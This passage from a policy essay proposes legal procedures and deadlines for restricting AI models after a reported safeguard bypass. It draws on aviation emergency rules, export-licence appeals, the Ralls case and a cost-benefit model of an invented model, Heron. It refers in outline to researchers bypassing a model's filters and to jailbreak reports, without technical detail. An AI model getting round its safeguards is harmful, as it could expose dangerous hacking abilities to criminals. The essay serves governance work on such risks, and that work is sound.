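Outsiders can also sue for information. Hale (2026) reported on 3 September, in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, that the nonprofit Protect Democracy was suing federal agencies over the secrecy of the administration's framework for testing AI models. The group alleges that officials could be using the framework to hide corruption. Nobody has published evidence of this, but the secrecy makes the allegation hard to disprove.

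An official has acknowledged that the framework is unclassified, which gives Protect Democracy one advantage. Agencies can withhold documents for other lawful reasons, but they can't rely on classification to withhold this one. The classified benchmark is much more likely to stay secret.

The suit may not produce an answer soon. The Electronic Frontier Foundation waited 14 months for its first copy of the VEP policy. If Protect Democracy waited as long, it would get its first documents in November 2027. By then the administration might have rewritten the framework, but developers could still learn how officials had judged earlier models.

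### What judges can correct

Courts are most useful against errors that a judge can recognize without expertise in hacking. A judge can decide whether chatbot access is an export by reading the law and BIS's past opinions. Emails and public statements can reveal a motive to punish a company, and dates can show whether officials wrote their reasons after making the decision. Lin relied on evidence of both motive and timing.

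Courts mostly can't decide how dangerous a bypass is. Even under the APA, a judge would normally ask whether officials had a reasonable basis for their conclusion, and wouldn't rate the danger independently. Under the export control act, a developer can't count on even that limited review. If Anthropic had shown a court that Kimi K2.7 could reproduce everything Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, the judge might well have treated that as one more fact for Lutnick to weigh.

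## How a decision can be both quick and open to challenge

Courts were too slow to help Anthropic in June, and officials thought that even a few days' delay was too dangerous. A senior White House official told Politico that after hours of fruitless calls "our hands were tied", according to the privacy association IAPP. If a bypass of a model's safeguards is helping criminals break into hospitals, officials can't wait a month for a hearing. But they could restrict the model first and defend the decision a few days later, which is how American law already treats pilots.

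### Grounding a pilot

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies pilots, mechanics and airlines. Before suspending a certificate, it normally has to give its reasons and let the holder respond, and an appeal puts the suspension on hold. If the FAA declares an emergency, it can suspend a certificate immediately. The holder can then ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there is an emergency.

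The NTSB's *Rules of Practice Governing Board Review of Federal Aviation Administration Emergency Determinations* (2003) traces this review to a law that the Board began applying in 2000. Before then, once the FAA declared an emergency, it could keep a pilot grounded until the Board decided the whole appeal, which the Board had 60 days to do.

The current deadlines come from a statute, the U.S. Code's *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates* (2020), and from the NTSB's regulations, the eCFR's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings*:

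- The holder has two days to ask for a review of the emergency, and the FAA has two days to reply.
- An NTSB judge rules in writing within five days of the request, without a hearing. If the judge rejects the emergency, the holder can go back to work while the appeal continues.
- A full hearing takes place within 30 days of the appeal, and the judge announces a decision at the end of it.
- If either side appeals again, the Board must give its final answer within 60 days of the original appeal.

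The Board doesn't have to accept the FAA's version of the facts when it decides the appeal. The rules forbid anyone with an interest in the case from discussing its merits privately with the judge. If someone does, the judge must put the message in the public record. Under a similar rule, Amazon and the other companies that contacted officials in June could still have called the officials who issue restrictions, but not the person reviewing a restriction.

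The five-day ruling gives the FAA a large advantage. The judge assumes that the FAA's factual allegations are true and asks whether lifting the order during the appeal would be unsafe. A coalition of aviation groups began pressing the NTSB for changes in 2009, and NBAA (2012), which represents business aviation, still considered the assumption unfair. The current rule keeps the assumption, though both sides can now submit evidence about whether there is an emergency.

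Anthropic would have lost its case under this assumption. If the FAA alleges that a pilot flew drunk, the danger is fairly obvious once a judge accepts the allegation. In June, the two sides disagreed about whether the bypass exposed dangerous abilities, so a judge who assumed that it did would have had little left to decide. The assumption is also less necessary with AI models, because testers can often repeat a bypass within hours.

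The NTSB's five days don't include weekends or holidays. If these rules had covered the June letter and Anthropic had filed its request on Monday 15 June, the ruling would have been due on 23 June, because the weekend and the federal holiday on 19 June wouldn't have counted. An AI developer would need a timetable set in calendar days.

Another section of the U.S. Code offers a way to handle secret evidence when the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) suspects a certificate holder of posing a threat, such as terrorism. A judge with a security clearance reads the classified material privately, and the holder can ask for an unclassified summary. Appeals go to a panel whose members also have clearances, don't work for the TSA and can see all the relevant documents. The holder receives a written explanation as full as national security allows.

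But the section guarantees a hearing only to individual American citizens and sets no deadline for it. Someone with a good case could therefore stay grounded for months. A process for AI models would need both the TSA procedure's safeguards for secret evidence and deadlines like those in ordinary aviation emergencies.

### Deadlines for disagreeing agencies

Agencies can also delay a decision by disagreeing among themselves. In late June the NSA and the Pentagon reportedly had not yet agreed that Fable 5 could return, although other agencies thought it was safe. The agencies had no published deadline for deciding.

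Ordinary export licences do have such deadlines. President Clinton set them in Executive Order 12981, which appears in the Federal Register's *Administration of Export Controls* (1995). In the version he signed, a dispute could climb through these stages:

| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First check | Commerce Department | 9 days |
| Recommendations | Each reviewing department | 30 days |
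| Disagreement | Chair of the Operating Committee, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | 14 days |
| First appeal | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
| Second appeal | Heads of departments, by majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
| Last appeal | President | 5 days to appeal, no deadline to decide |

The order requires an application to be settled or sent to the president within 90 days, which is the combined length of the stages before his decision. A department that wants to refuse a licence must give reasons and cite the law. If it doesn't do so within 30 days, the others can treat it as having no objection. Only a Senate-confirmed official, or somebody acting in such a post, can make the first appeal, so junior staff can't prolong a dispute by themselves. A similar rule in June would have required the NSA and the Pentagon to explain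 their objections or let Fable 5 return.

Clinton told Congress that the order would make licensing "more efficient and transparent for exporters", according to the White House's *Administration of Export Controls* (1995). However, only agencies can use the appeals, and the order gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. A case can also take longer than 90 days, because the count leaves out time spent on some tasks, such as checking a foreign buyer or waiting for information from the applicant.

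This procedure is too slow for an emergency. If Anthropic had applied for a licence on 12 June and the agencies had disputed the application at every stage, it might not have reached President Trump until 10 September. The letter didn't go through this procedure.

### Evidence that a company can answer

In March 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies that planned to build wind farms near a US Navy installation in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, imposed temporary restrictions. After 57 days, President Obama replaced them with an order that Ralls sell the companies.

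Ralls had been able to present its own evidence but not to see the government's. After the ruling, the law firm Morgan Lewis wrote that officials typically shared nothing about the basis for such decisions.

Ralls sued and won an important point on appeal. According to the headnotes to the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014), the government must tell a company about the action against it, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Officials may still withhold classified evidence, and the president doesn't have to reveal his thinking on sensitive security questions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who wrote the opinion, dissented twelve years later when the same court ruled against Anthropic in the Pentagon case.

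Ralls waited more than 21 months for its victory. Obama signed his order on 28 September 2012 and the court ruled on 15 July 2014, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2014). The judges told a lower court to make sure that Ralls could see the evidence and answer it, as Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014) explains, but they didn't give the company its wind farms back.

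Anthropic still owned its models in June, so a court might not have found that it had lost property as Ralls had. But the reasoning in Ralls's case fits this dispute well. Officials could probably have given Anthropic a written description of the technique and withheld only the classified intelligence about Chinese spies, if there was any.

The Ralls judges also addressed restrictions that end before a court can rule on them. They considered 57 days too short for a company to take a case all the way to the Supreme Court, so the end of the temporary restrictions didn't by itself end the dispute. The June controls were even shorter, so this precedent may help Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued, if it can show it is reasonably likely to face the same restriction again.

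### When to restrict first

These procedures set deadlines for officials but don't specify how much evidence they need before they act. A simple calculation can help. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *H* the daily harm of leaving it available if it is, and *C* the daily harm of restricting it if it isn't.

Leaving the model available has an expected cost of *pH* a day, and restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Restriction is therefore the better choice when:

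*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*H* + *C*)

The model Heron is invented, as are the numbers here. If Heron is dangerous, leaving it available does $40 million of harm a day. If it is harmless, restricting it costs its developer and users $10 million a day. Officials should restrict it when *p*, the probability that it is dangerous, is above 10 / (40 + 10), or 20 percent.

When officials first hear of the bypass, they think there is a 30 percent chance that Heron is dangerous. Leaving Heron available has an expected cost of $12 million a day, compared with $7 million for restricting it, so they should restrict it even though they think it is probably harmless.

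They should also test it quickly. Suppose a one-day test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones. If Heron passes, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives:

*p* = (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.087

If Heron passes the test, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 8.7 percent, below the 20 percent threshold, and officials should lift the restriction. If it fails, the chance rises to 77.4 percent and the restriction should continue. The original evidence justified restricting Heron for a day or two, but it doesn't justify keeping Heron offline for a month without running the test.

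Officials often have a third option. Suppose a filter that blocks only the reported technique would prevent three-quarters of the harm, and would cost $1 million a day if Heron is harmless. The expected daily costs, in millions of dollars, are then:

| Chance that Heron is dangerous | Leave it alone | Block the technique | Withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.7% (it passes the test) | 3.5 | 1.8 | 9.1 |
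| 30% (first report) | 12.0 | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| 77.4% (it fails the test) | 31.0 | 8.0 | 2.3 |

On the first report, the filter is better than doing nothing or withdrawing Heron. But if the developer needs three days to build the filter, officials would do better to withdraw Heron until then than to leave it available. The filter is also worth keeping for a while after Heron passes the test, because it has so few drawbacks.

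### What the calculation leaves out

The formula gives equal weight to a million dollars of harm to hospital patients and a million dollars of lost sales, even though a patient may never recover from a delayed operation and a developer may win back some customers. Officials can allow for permanent harm by choosing a larger *H*, but the developer can then dispute their choice.

A disagreement about *H* can matter more than one about the evidence. Suppose officials put the daily harm at $190 million because they know many waterworks are exposed, while Heron's developer puts it at $10 million. With *C* still at $10 million, the officials' threshold is 5 percent and the developer's is 50 percent. Even if both sides think there is a 30 percent chance that Heron is dangerous, they will reach opposite decisions. Further tests of Heron may not help, because the disagreement is about the waterworks.

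*H* should also include only harm that the restriction would prevent, so it would be close to zero if criminals could switch to an equally capable downloadable model the same day.

The costs can change too. Customers may put up with a weekend without Heron but sign contracts with a rival after two weeks. If that raised *C* from $10 million to $40 million a day, the threshold would rise from 20 to 50 percent. A restriction should therefore require stronger evidence the longer it lasts.

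Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely. Their main use is to make each side commit to its assumptions, so that a third party can see where the two disagree.

### A timetable

The timetable below is an invented example that combines parts of these procedures. No government has adopted it. It covers restrictions on models that people already use, and weekends count toward its deadlines.

| Time | Step |
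|---|---|
| Start | The agency gives the developer written reasons, instructions for repeating the bypass and the baseline it used. The narrowest limit that would adequately reduce the danger takes effect at once. |
| Day 2 | The developer replies with its own tests and any objection to the limit. |
| Day 5 | A reviewer from outside the agency, with a security clearance and a team of testers, keeps, changes or ends the limit. |
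| Day 14 | The limit expires unless the agency presents new evidence and the reviewer renews it, for at most 14 days at a time. |
| Day 60 | Emergency limits end. To restrict the model for longer, the agency must have won a full hearing. |
| Within 30 days of the end | The reviewer publishes the reasons, the test results and each side's estimates, leaving out details that would help attackers. |

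The written reasons and instructions give the developer something specific to answer, as the judges in Ralls required. The agency also has to state its baseline so the developer can run the same comparison.

A narrow limit should let defenders keep as much use of the model as possible. It might stop the model from writing exploits but still let it fix known flaws, or pause new accounts while hospitals and banks that the developer has already vetted keep their access.

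If a restriction expires automatically, officials must find better evidence to extend it, and they can't use an old suspicion to bargain for unrelated concessions. In June, by contrast, Anthropic had to negotiate for weeks to get its models back, CyberScoop reported.

Two days is a short time for a developer to reply, but probably enough. On the evening of the June order, Anthropic had already compared the reported results with what other models could do, and promised more details within 24 hours. It later said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and that it would begin temporary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity.

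### The June dispute under this timetable

On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department would have sent Anthropic a written notice instead of making a demand by phone. The notice would have described Amazon's technique and named the ability that officials feared it would unlock.

The first limit would have covered only Fable 5, because the technique bypassed Fable 5's filters. Those filters already redirected risky requests to the older Opus 4.8, so Anthropic might have been able to redirect all code repair requests to it over the weekend. That would have annoyed many programmers, but everyone else could have kept using Fable 5, and trusted partners could have kept Mythos 5. If Anthropic couldn't make the change within hours, officials would have had a reasonable case for suspending Fable 5 until it could.

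By Sunday 14 June, Anthropic would have submitted its comparison with other models, including the numbers of attempts and false alarms that its public account left out.

The reviewer would have ruled by Wednesday 17 June. Her testers would have repeated Anthropic's comparison and then tried Amazon's technique on harder code containing flaws that only a Mythos-level model could find. If Fable 5 had found nothing that weaker models couldn't, she could have ended the limit 13 days before the Commerce Department lifted its controls. If it had found the harder flaws, the limit would have stayed, and Anthropic would have had to admit that its comparison had missed the danger.

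Officials would have needed separate evidence for their suspicions about China. If they were worried only about the South Korean telecommunications company, the reviewer could have noted that Anthropic had already cut it off. But if they had proof that Chinese spies were using Mythos 5, she might have upheld a much broader restriction, even if Amazon's bypass was trivial.

The reviewer couldn't have settled every disagreement, though. Congress would have had to decide in advance whether to judge the bypass by what it added to existing tools, as Anthropic wanted, or by the power of the model behind it, as the officials wanted. Otherwise, she would have been making policy herself. If Congress had chosen the officials' test, Anthropic could have lost even if she agreed with the company on every technical point.

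### Where the process could fail

Secret evidence would still put the developer at a disadvantage. For example, its engineers couldn't point out that officials had tested the wrong version of the model. A second expert with a security clearance could argue the developer's side, but couldn't discuss the secret material with the company. Officials might also classify evidence just to avoid an awkward reply.

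One protection would be for the reviewer to ignore any test of the model's ability that officials wouldn't let the developer repeat. Officials could still keep secret who the attackers are and which waterworks are exposed. This rule would sometimes exclude good evidence, for instance if the NSA had tested the model with its own secret hacking methods. The NSA could avoid that by designing a similar test that it was willing to share.

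Both sides could also abuse the deadlines. An agency might let a limit expire on Friday and issue a nearly identical one on Monday. A developer might block only the exact wording in the report and claim to have fixed the problem, or delay giving the testers access. A rival company could abuse the process too, by sending officials an alarming report on the morning of a competitor's launch.

The reviewer could require new evidence before starting another 14-day period, and could test reworded versions of the technique before accepting a fix. The period could pause while a developer withholds access, as it does for export licences when an applicant owes information. A company that reports a rival's model could be required to give the reviewer its evidence and disclose its interest. Officials should still take the report seriously, because it may be correct.

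Publishing estimates would discourage exaggeration only slowly, because outsiders would need many cases to tell whether an agency regularly overstates danger, and there may be only a few a year.

The five-day deadline depends on having testers on call. Sending every reported jailbreak to the reviewer would soon create a backlog like the one at the national vulnerability database. The reviewer should therefore take only cases in which an agency has restricted a model. Developers and agencies could handle other reports.

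The rules also have to cover missed deadlines. If the agency is late with its evidence, the limit should end, just as a department that stays silent about an export licence loses its chance to object. Applying the same rule when the reviewer is late would be reckless, because a dangerous model could return if a tester fell ill. The reviewer could have one five-day extension, after which the limit would end unless the agency persuaded a court to extend it.

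This process can do little about models whose weights are already public. For those models, officials would usually do more good by warning likely victims and helping them install patches.

Officials can justify a pause on weaker evidence before a developer publishes the weights, because a two-week delay does the developer fairly little harm and a mistaken release is permanent. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, it promised to publish the weights about two weeks later. That would have been long enough for a ruling under this timetable, but an American reviewer would have had no practical way to make a Chinese company wait for one.
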